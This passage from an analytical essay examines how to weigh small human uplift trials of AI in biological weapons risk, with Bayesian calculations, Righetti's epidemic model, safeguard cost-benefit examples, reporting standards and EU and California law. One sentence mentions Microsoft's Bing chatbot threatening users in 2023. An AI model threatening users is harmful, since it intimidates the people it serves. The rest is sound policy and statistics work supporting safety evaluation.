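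Casper and colleagues reply that setting too high a standard for evidence makes evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. There is also no record of an unprecedented disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed in 1986, and those successes made it easier for engineers to neglect the warnings. Nine successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28%.

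Casper and colleagues also recall how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation. This is a good reason to ask who gains from waiting. But in both cases the danger turned out to be real, and a fair test of early action would also count false alarms. Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 researchers had not disclosed ties to companies that AI rules might affect. Like 1a3orn's questions about who funded the other side, this justifies a closer look at the argument but doesn't refute it.

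In their best argument, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, for example by requiring them to register a model, report incidents or let outsiders assess the risks. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that it is a reason not to postpone process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

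The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Casper and Bommasani both coauthored Peppin's review, and Bommasani's group also called for a registry and incident reporting, although Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role. The two sides still disagree about cost. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering too many models "practically negligible" because it is only some extra paperwork. That is plausible for registration, but they don't estimate what their other proposals would cost a small developer. Good evidence can be expensive; the 2025 laboratory trial cost $1.9 million.

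### What one result is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much a single study should change someone's mind. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that an effect exists divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is

odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if the effect exists / chance of the result if it doesn't).

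A significant result multiplies the odds of an effect by the study's power divided by its false-positive rate. With a false-positive rate of 5%, that factor is 0.30/0.05 = 6 at 30% power and 16 at 80%. A null result multiplies the odds of *no* effect by (1 − 0.05)/(1 − power), which is about 1.4 at 30% power and 4.8 at 80%.

| Probability of an effect beforehand | Significant, 30% power | Significant, 80% power | Null, 30% power | Null, 80% power |
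|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 64% | 8% | 2% |
| 20% | 60% | 80% | 16% | 5% |
| 50% | 86% | 94% | 42% | 17% |

A null result from a weak study should hardly change an estimate of risk, and Peppin and colleagues relied on two such results. RAND's study had about a 12% chance of detecting a true benefit of half a standard deviation, and each of OpenAI's corrected tests had about an 8% chance. Together, the two null results multiply the odds against a benefit of that size by less than 1.2. Peppin and colleagues' point about the later steps toward a weapon is much stronger than their argument from these results, and doesn't depend on either trial.

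The 153-person laboratory trial is stronger evidence. At the power that Hong and colleagues calculated, its null result multiplies the odds of no effect, compared with an odds ratio of 2, by 0.95/(1 − 0.36), or about 1.5. Compared with an odds ratio of 3, the factor is 0.95/(1 − 0.73), or about 3.5. The exact test has lower power, which reduces these factors to about 1.3 and 2.3.

Calling the result "not significant" leaves out its direction. Given nine successes in total, the observed split of four with AI and five without is about 2.4 times as likely if AI has no effect as if AI doubles the odds of success, and about six times as likely as if AI triples them. So someone who started at 50-50 between no effect and a tripling should now give the tripling about a one in seven chance.

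Selective reporting weakens the evidence from a significant result. Suppose a team makes five independent attempts, each with 30% power, and reports only the best. The chance that at least one attempt is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, if the effect exists, and 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, if it doesn't. A significant result therefore multiplies the odds that the effect exists by about 3.7, compared with 6 for a single attempt. The reduction is larger when power is higher. At 80% power, the factor falls from 16 to 4.4.

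A p-value just under 0.05 is also weaker evidence than these factors suggest, because they average over all significant results, including those with much smaller p-values. In a one-sided test, a result that barely reaches significance multiplies the odds by about 3, whether the power is 30% or 80%.

The factors also don't allow for bias. If a flaw such as unblinded grading had a one-in-ten chance of producing a significant result anyway, the factor at 80% power would drop from 16 to 5.7. With the same chance of bias, even an infinitely large trial would have a factor below 7.

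Some researchers prefer not to use probabilities. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) instead grades the quality and direction of the evidence, because exact probabilities could be hard to justify. It treats weak evidence as a reason to seek more, through outside assessments and incident reports. Grades are a sensible way to describe evidence, and the starting probabilities in the table are certainly guesses. But anyone deciding whether to pay for a safeguard has to compare its cost with the number of lives it can be expected to save, which can't be calculated from a grade of "weak".

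### From a success rate to expected deaths

Even with a precise estimate of uplift, estimating harm takes further steps. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) works through them for one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people deliberately starts an epidemic. Peppin and colleagues had asked for this kind of whole-chain analysis.

Righetti multiplies six factors separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else. These are the central estimates for the science and engineering graduates.

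| Factor | Today | With much more capable AI | Could an uplift trial measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money | 20 million | 20 million | No |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 1% | 11% | Yes |
| Share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles | 26% | 26% | Partly |
| Share who would try in a given year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million | No |
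| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | No |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | No |

(Righetti's table labels the 26% as the share of people who would be stopped, but the totals only work if it is the share who succeed.)

In a randomized trial, the AI in this scenario enables ten more graduates in every hundred to complete the laboratory work within three months. It also helps people write attack plans that score 7 out of 9 on RAND's scale. Righetti estimates that without new safeguards, such an AI would raise the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%. That means 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion at the value US agencies put on a life.

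Only about a third of the increase in probability comes from the ten points the trial would measure. On Righetti's central figures, that change alone would raise the annual probability to about 0.5%. The rest comes from assumptions that AI would also double the success rate of biology PhDs, raise everyone else's tenfold, and make people without PhDs twice as likely to try. These are reasonable guesses, but a trial of science graduates wouldn't test any of them.

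Righetti's 90% range for annual deaths with the more capable AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000. The headline figures are medians, and when outcomes are this lopsided, the average is much higher. If the simulated results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for quantities with a few very large values, the average is about four times the median. The increase would then be closer to 50,000 deaths a year than 12,000.

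Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Their combined median estimate rose from 2,000 deaths a year to 8,000, while Righetti's rose from 2,000 to 14,000. The median for the six experts alone rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. All eleven reviewers had read Righetti's estimates first, so their broad agreement is weaker support than it would be if they had made their estimates independently.

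The laboratory trial's 95% interval ended at +6.9 percentage points, below the ten points in Righetti's scenario. This is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 hadn't reached that level, particularly since the trial's tasks were simpler than a complete procedure. But the interval includes a rise of five points, which in Righetti's model would be enough to double the annual probability of an epidemic, though from a very low starting point.

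Real attackers may also give up sooner than volunteers. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing the study, and participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. Righetti assumes that of the would-be attackers who work for a month, only about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year.

### Evidence too dangerous to publish

Outsiders can't check all of Righetti's factors. The estimate of a 20% chance that a release would start an epidemic is based largely on private conversations with experts, and Righetti left out details that might help an attacker, offering them only to some decision-makers. The stated range is 10% to 40%, so this one factor could halve or double the final estimate.

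Secrecy of this kind is a problem for anyone who insists on published proof, because the most convincing demonstration of a dangerous ability may also be the riskiest to publish. It also makes the absence of published alarming studies weaker evidence of safety. Suppose researchers would produce an alarming study 80% of the time if the danger were real, and never if it were not. If they published everything, the absence of an alarming study would multiply the odds of no danger by 1/0.2, or 5. If they withheld half of the alarming studies, the factor would be only 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

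Secrecy can protect weak evidence from criticism, and companies also have legal reasons for it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about putting product risks in writing, because an opposing lawyer might use the documents in court. They propose that developers publish redacted reports and give governments the full versions.

Hong and colleagues handled the problem well. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication before authorizing it. The team then released its detailed results, analysis plan and code. Two of the trial's funders, one of them an AI industry group, each had a representative on the board, so the board wasn't fully independent. Still, outsiders can check far more of this trial than of the MIT hackathon.

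### What to believe and what to do

A weak study can be a good reason to act without being a good reason to believe that the danger is real. *Position* (2026), a paper about research on misaligned AI, distinguishes precaution, which governs what people do under uncertainty, from rigor, which governs how they describe it. It also warns that presenting weak evidence as strong can divert limited safety resources from real vulnerabilities.

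Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model matches the AI in Righetti's scenario. If it does, the harm is $100 billion a year, and a safeguard would prevent half of it. The safeguard is then worth

0.05 × 0.5 × $100 billion = $2.5 billion a year.

If a safeguard costs $0.5 billion, including the time legitimate users lose when it blocks them by mistake, it is easily worth having, even though the model is probably harmless.

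Now suppose the only available safeguard also stops a lot of useful medical research and costs $3 billion a year. The company and its users pay that cost whether or not the model is dangerous, and there is a 95% chance that they get nothing for it. On these figures, the restriction does more harm than good. An argument for precaution that leaves out this cost could justify almost any restriction, as long as someone could imagine a large enough disaster.

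The company could run a study first to find out whether the model is that capable.

| Result of the study | Probability that the model is that capable | Value of the safeguard per year | Worth $0.5 billion? | Worth $3 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No study yet | 5% | $2.5 billion | Yes | No |
| Significant, 30% power | 24% | $12 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Null, 30% power | 3.7% | $1.9 billion | Yes | No |
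| Null, 80% power | 1.1% | $0.55 billion | Barely | No |

None of these results would change the decision about the cheap safeguard, so the company shouldn't wait for the study before adding it. Casper and colleagues' argument is strongest for cheap measures like this one. The decision about the expensive safeguard does depend on the evidence, and the demand for a high standard of proof is strongest for measures of that kind.

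The costs and the 5% are invented, and whether a safeguard is worthwhile also depends heavily on the estimate of harm. If the company used the average outcome instead of the median, the harm would be about four times as large, and even the $3 billion safeguard would be worthwhile before any study. If it used the six experts' figures, the harm would be about $17.5 billion a year, and the cheap safeguard would narrowly fail to be worthwhile. The safeguard would also prevent much less than half of the harm if people could get the same help from another company's model.

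Righetti concludes that risks of this size call for "action, but not overreaction", and compares the right response to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars. Filtering dangerous requests is one such response. Anthropic made a similar choice when it added safeguards to Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them.

The same reasoning applies to the significance cut-off in a trial that will trigger a safeguard. Suppose a miss is four times as serious as a false alarm, the reverse of the usual convention, and there is a 20% chance that AI has a true effect of half a standard deviation. In a one-sided test with 25 people per arm, the best cut-off is about 19% instead of 5%. Power rises from 54% to about 81%, and the expected harm from mistakes falls by about a quarter. If a miss is 20 times as serious, the best rule is to add the safeguard whenever the AI arm scores higher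 at all, even though a model with no effect would trigger it half the time.

A company that uses a looser significance cut-off to decide on safeguards shouldn't use it to make stronger claims. At a cut-off of 19%, a significant result multiplies the odds of an effect by only about 4, compared with about 11 at the usual 5%.

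## Standards for running, reporting and weighing small studies

A loose significance cut-off may suit a decision about safeguards, but some researchers want a much stricter one for new claims that AI causes an effect. In May 2026, Kelly and colleagues published 33 guidelines for randomized trials of AI, borrowing from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. They recommend a cut-off of 0.005 for such claims, instead of the usual 0.05.

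These guidelines are voluntary, and Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the guidelines improve research. Some laws bind AI developers but leave almost all statistical choices to them.

### What a cut-off of 0.005 would do

The argument for a significance cut-off of 0.005 is that the field is young, researchers can analyze the same trial in many ways, and an early false positive could set a bad precedent. When AI has no effect, the stricter cut-off reduces the chance of a significant result from 5% to 0.5%. METR's slowdown (p of about 0.03) and the fall in detection in Poland (p = 0.0089) would not meet it. The difference in average scores in Anthropic's Opus 4 trial would, unless the unexplained "± 13%" was a standard error.

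Kelly and colleagues don't want researchers to discard results that miss the significance cut-off. They recommend describing evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of "significant" or "nonsignificant". They also allow a looser cut-off for direct replications and for pre-registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

The drawback is that small trials would miss many more real effects. This table gives the chance that a two-sided test detects a true effect of half a standard deviation.

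| People per arm | Power at 0.05 | Power at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 4% |
| 25 | 41% | 13% |
| 55 | 74% | 41% |
| 75 | 86% | 58% |

Kelly and colleagues tell researchers to recruit enough people for the stricter cut-off, and to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations if they have no better estimate. With 80% power, that takes about 170 to 300 people per arm. The 2025 laboratory trial cost more than $12,000 per participant, so a trial of this size would cost roughly $4 million to $7 million at that rate. An online persuasion experiment of the same size would cost less than £2,000 in payments to participants. The standard is therefore practical for persuasion research but too expensive for most laboratory work.

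Adopting the 0.005 cut-off without enlarging the trial also makes significant results exaggerate the true effect more. With ten people per arm, a result can reach p < 0.005 only if the observed difference is at least 1.4 standard deviations. If the true effect is half a standard deviation, every positive result that meets the cut-off will be at least 2.8 times too large.

Kelly and colleagues propose the 0.005 significance level only for claims about what AI does, but a developer could easily cite it to dismiss a worrying result. A developer who used it to decide on safeguards would miss a half-standard-deviation benefit 87% of the time in a trial with 25 people per arm.

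### Grading and openness

Several of the other guidelines take little extra work. Kelly and colleagues want researchers to choose one main outcome in advance, along with the smallest effect that would matter in practice. Graders should not know which work had AI help, and their agreement should reach a set minimum, such as 0.70 on a standard reliability measure.

Kelly and colleagues also define four levels of openness, and argue that researchers should make stronger causal claims only at higher levels.

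| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | The team reports whether it pre-registered the study, shared its data and so on |
| Sharing | Others can get the data, code and materials |
| Verification | An independent party confirms that these are complete and that the code produces the reported results |
| Repeatability | Others rerun the analysis, try different analyses or repeat the study with new people |

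The 2025 laboratory trial comes close to the sharing level because its code and analysis plan are published. Anthropic's Opus 4 trial doesn't meet even the disclosure level, because the company didn't report whether it had assigned people at random. Openness makes errors easier to find, but it doesn't make the results of a trial with three people per arm more precise.

### What the people running these trials suggest

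For their March 2026 study, Paskov and colleagues asked researchers what goes wrong in practice. They contacted 53 people and interviewed 16, only one of whom worked at an AI company. From the interviews, they identified nine problems and a set of possible remedies.

| Problem | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|
| A trial covers only some of the ways to do harm | A shared library of tasks, which several organizations build together |
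| Control groups have different resources | Common conventions for what controls may use |
| The people of interest are hard to recruit | Studying gradual product launches as natural experiments |
| Participants differ in their skill with AI | Measuring that skill, training everyone, balancing it across arms |
| The model changes during the study | Fixed model versions that the provider keeps available |
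| Controls use AI or learn from people who have it | Monitoring, restricted laptops, an amnesty for people who admit it |
| Participants expect AI to help | Blinding the graders and analysts, which is only a partial fix |
| Companies withhold details | Advisory boards, with fuller reports for selected readers |
| Results are hard to apply to later models | Better documentation and combining several kinds of study |

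Most of these problems are familiar from medicine or economics. Paskov and colleagues rated only one, the model changing during the study, as specific to language models. Drug trials don't normally have this problem, because a company wouldn't change the drug partway through without telling the doctors.

Dropping everyone who admits to using AI under an amnesty could remove the most resourceful people from the control group and make AI look more helpful than it is. Kelly and colleagues recommend keeping all participants in their assigned groups for the main analysis and adjusting for rule-breaking in a separate analysis.

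### A reporting standard that leaves out human trials

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed reporting standard for dangerous-capability tests, covers only tests of models on their own. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, drawn up in consultation with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The criteria include reporting the margin of error, how closely the graders agreed and what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. A badly designed test can still get full marks, because the criteria assess only how well the test is reported.

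Developers' reports fell short of the standard even on benchmarks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from that spring with the standard. The companies gave many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of the reports.

In an appendix, McCaslin and colleagues give provisional advice on human uplift trials, based on interviews with people who had run them. They recommend that researchers describe how they recruited participants, what training in using AI they gave them, and whether the model had its safeguards in place. They also recommend that researchers make clear what the trial does and doesn't have the statistical power to show, especially when it is small. Following this last recommendation would have prevented much of the confusion over RAND's and OpenAI's results.

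The standard does cover human baselines, for which Kevin Wei and colleagues had published a checklist earlier in 2025. McCaslin and colleagues cite that work in their own criteria. A developer that compares its model with people should report:

- who the people were and how it recruited them
- how they scored, and how their test differed from the model's
- how much time they had and how much they used
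- what resources they could use
- how it motivated them to do well

Unmotivated participants produce a low baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous. METR had this problem when its pay scheme rewarded people for giving up on long tasks. If a developer has no human baseline, it should explain why and offer another comparison, such as thresholds from a panel of experts.

### What the law requires

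The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes how they can do this. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's requirements for these developers since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

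Companies that sign the code agree to use state-of-the-art evaluations, and the code lists human uplift studies among its examples. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can express these estimates with a word such as "moderate". None of the code's measures on analyzing or accepting risk sets a minimum sample size or level of statistical power.

Signatories must define measurable risk levels and leave a safety margin for uncertainty, taking into account how accurate similar assessments have been. A company that ran a small trial, with ten people per group, and measured a ratio of 2.53 against a limit of 2.8 would struggle to argue that it had left any margin.

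METR's (2025) example safety framework, partly derived from the code, includes scientific standards for internal validity (whether a study's design supports its conclusion), external validity and reproducibility. A regulator could use such standards to object to an underpowered trial. Under the code, evaluators must also work to bring out a model's full abilities, using methods that match what potential misusers could do (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2025). Signatories must bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or a reasonable search finds nobody (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing*, 2025).

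California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law (*California SB 53*, 2025). Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes their capability thresholds. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. The law sets no minimum sample size, statistical power or margin of error. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It is unclear whether presenting a weak null result as proof of safety would break that rule.

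Two details of the law could still affect how companies run trials. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information already available in much the same form from other sources, so a comparison with the internet is legally relevant even though the law doesn't require a control group. Developers must also describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. If guidelines like Kelly's became an accepted standard, large developers would have to explain how they addressed them. New York's RAISE Act also requires public reporting of safety evaluations, according to Paskov and colleagues.

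Companies sometimes set statistical conditions of their own. In its creative biology trial of Opus 4.6, Anthropic required a significant difference before treating the result as a warning. Unless the company also sets a minimum power, a condition like this favors small trials, because they often miss real effects. If a model raised scores by half a standard deviation, a trial with ten people per arm would fail to trigger the warning 82% of the time.

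### A procedure for weighing one study

These documents are mostly written for people who run or report studies, but someone assessing risk needs to know what to conclude from a study that already exists. The procedure below is a new proposal that builds on the sources above, and nobody has tested or adopted it.

| Step | What the answer permits |
|---|---|
| Name the type of claim | One sound demonstration supports "this can happen". "AI makes this more likely" needs a control group. Neither gives the probability of an attack. |
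| Count the independent units | The number of people, teams or clinics limits how precise the result can be, however many answers they produced. |
| State the minimum detectable effect | A null result is evidence against effects larger than this, and weak evidence against smaller ones. |
| Check grader agreement and blinding | Poor agreement weakens a null result. Graders who knew which work had AI help weaken a positive one. |
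| Ask which conditions the team tried, and why | With a complete record, the estimate can stand. Without one, it may be the best of several. Worst-case conditions support claims only about determined users. |
| Put the interval beside the decision threshold | An interval entirely above or below the threshold settles the matter for that task and those people. An interval that includes it doesn't. |
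| Look for repetition | One study supports a provisional claim. Similar results from other teams support a general one. |
| Set an expiry date | The conclusion holds until a stronger model or better tools appear, or until a fixed date. Null results expire first. |

The interval and the threshold have to be in the same units, which is easiest when the threshold is itself a trial result, as in Righetti's scenario.

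### The procedure applied to 20 people

Suppose a developer recruits 20 people with no training in biology. Ten use only the internet, and the other ten also use the developer's new model. Everyone answers five written problems and gets an average score out of 100. The developer said beforehand that it would add safeguards unless the trial ruled out an increase of 10 points or more. Individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

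The assessor can complete much of the assessment before seeing any results. The claim compares performance on written problems, so no result can show that novices would succeed in a laboratory. The trial produces 100 answers but has only 20 independent units. Its minimum detectable effect is about 26 points, more than twice the developer's threshold.

Two graders score every answer without knowing which participants had the model, and their combined reliability is 0.71, just above the minimum that Kelly and colleagues give as an example. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the arms is 19 points. It would still be 16 points with perfect grading, so better graders would not make the trial precise enough.

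The developer removed the model's safeguards to imitate a determined attacker. It tested three sets of instructions on other volunteers and used the best one in the trial. Choosing the instructions this way was acceptable because the trial's participants were new. If the developer had run three full trials and published only the best, a useless model would have appeared to give a benefit of nearly 8 points on average.

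**An alarming result.** The group with the model averages 65 and the control group 40, a difference of 25 points with an interval from 6 to 44 and a p-value of about 0.01. The assessor can conclude that the model probably helped people like these with problems like these. The evidence is suggestive by the standard of Kelly and colleagues.

The size of the benefit is much less certain. Only a difference of at least 19 points could have been significant, so if the true benefit were 10 points, any significant positive result would have overstated it by at least 90%. Most, but not all, of the interval lies above the threshold of 10. The developer can't rule out an increase of 10 points, so it adds the safeguards. Nobody has repeated the trial, and another team should run a larger one next. The estimate of 25 points won't apply to the next model, but the developer should keep the safeguards because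 a stronger model would probably help at least as much.

**A null result.** Now suppose the group with the model averages 44 and the control group again averages 40, a difference of 4 points with an interval from −15 to +23. The assessor can conclude that an increase of more than 23 points is unlikely, but not that the model provides no meaningful uplift, as a press release might claim. The interval includes both zero and the 10-point threshold, so the developer still can't rule out an increase that large, and under its own rule it adds the safeguards here too.

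A null result should expire within six months, or sooner if the developer releases a stronger model or gives the tested model new tools. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to predict how a model's performance will improve over the next three to six months, so the result shouldn't outlast that forecast.

Both results lead to the same decision, and the developer could have known this was likely before recruiting anyone. The study could have ruled out a 10-point increase only if the group with the model had scored about 9 points below the controls. A model with no effect would pass only 18% of the time. For it to have an 80% chance of passing, the study would need about 63 people per arm.

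If the developer had instead promised to add safeguards only when a trial proved an increase of more than 10 points, neither result would have triggered them. With ten people per arm, the choice of rule affects the decision more than the data do. The developer should therefore choose the rule in advance, based on what the safeguards cost and how much harm they could prevent.

### Cost, secrecy and speed

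Large trials are expensive, and Kelly and colleagues concede that smaller teams may find their guidelines hard to meet. But some of their recommendations are inexpensive, such as testing participants before assigning them to arms and adjusting for those scores in the analysis. If the earlier scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the final ones, the adjustment removes about half of the variance between people, and 10 people per arm provide nearly as much information as 20 would without it.

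Pooling data can help even more. If five teams each ran the invented trial with the same model, tasks and grading, the margin of error on the combined difference would fall from 19 points to about 8. A combined estimate below 2 points would then rule out a 10-point increase. This assumes that the effect is the same for every team, and the margin would be wider if it varied. A flaw in a shared task would affect every team's results, so a library needs more than one task for each skill.

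The need for secrecy doesn't justify withholding basic facts such as the number of people per arm or the method of assigning them. For details that would be dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish that body's statement. California lets companies redact their reports to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other reasons, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

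Outside researchers also need access to the models. Signatories of the European code must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models on the market, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These rules would make it much easier to repeat studies independently, although researchers would still need money for participants.

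The hardest objection to answer is that rigorous studies are slow. Paskov and colleagues note that a rigorous study of a long task can take months or years, and by then both the model and the question may have changed. Teams can save time by keeping a registered plan, tested tasks and trained graders ready for the next model. They can also use gradual product launches to compare customers who get a new tool early with those who get it later. This could work well for measuring programmers' productivity, but it won't work for biological weapons, because no company can run an experiment that measures risk by counting its customers' successful attacks.

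Developers also need time to think about the results. McCaslin and colleagues want them to disclose how long their safety teams had between the tests and the release, because some teams have had only days or hours. When a model is due for release before an adequate trial can finish, the developer can release it with safeguards and loosen them later if the trial shows they aren't needed.
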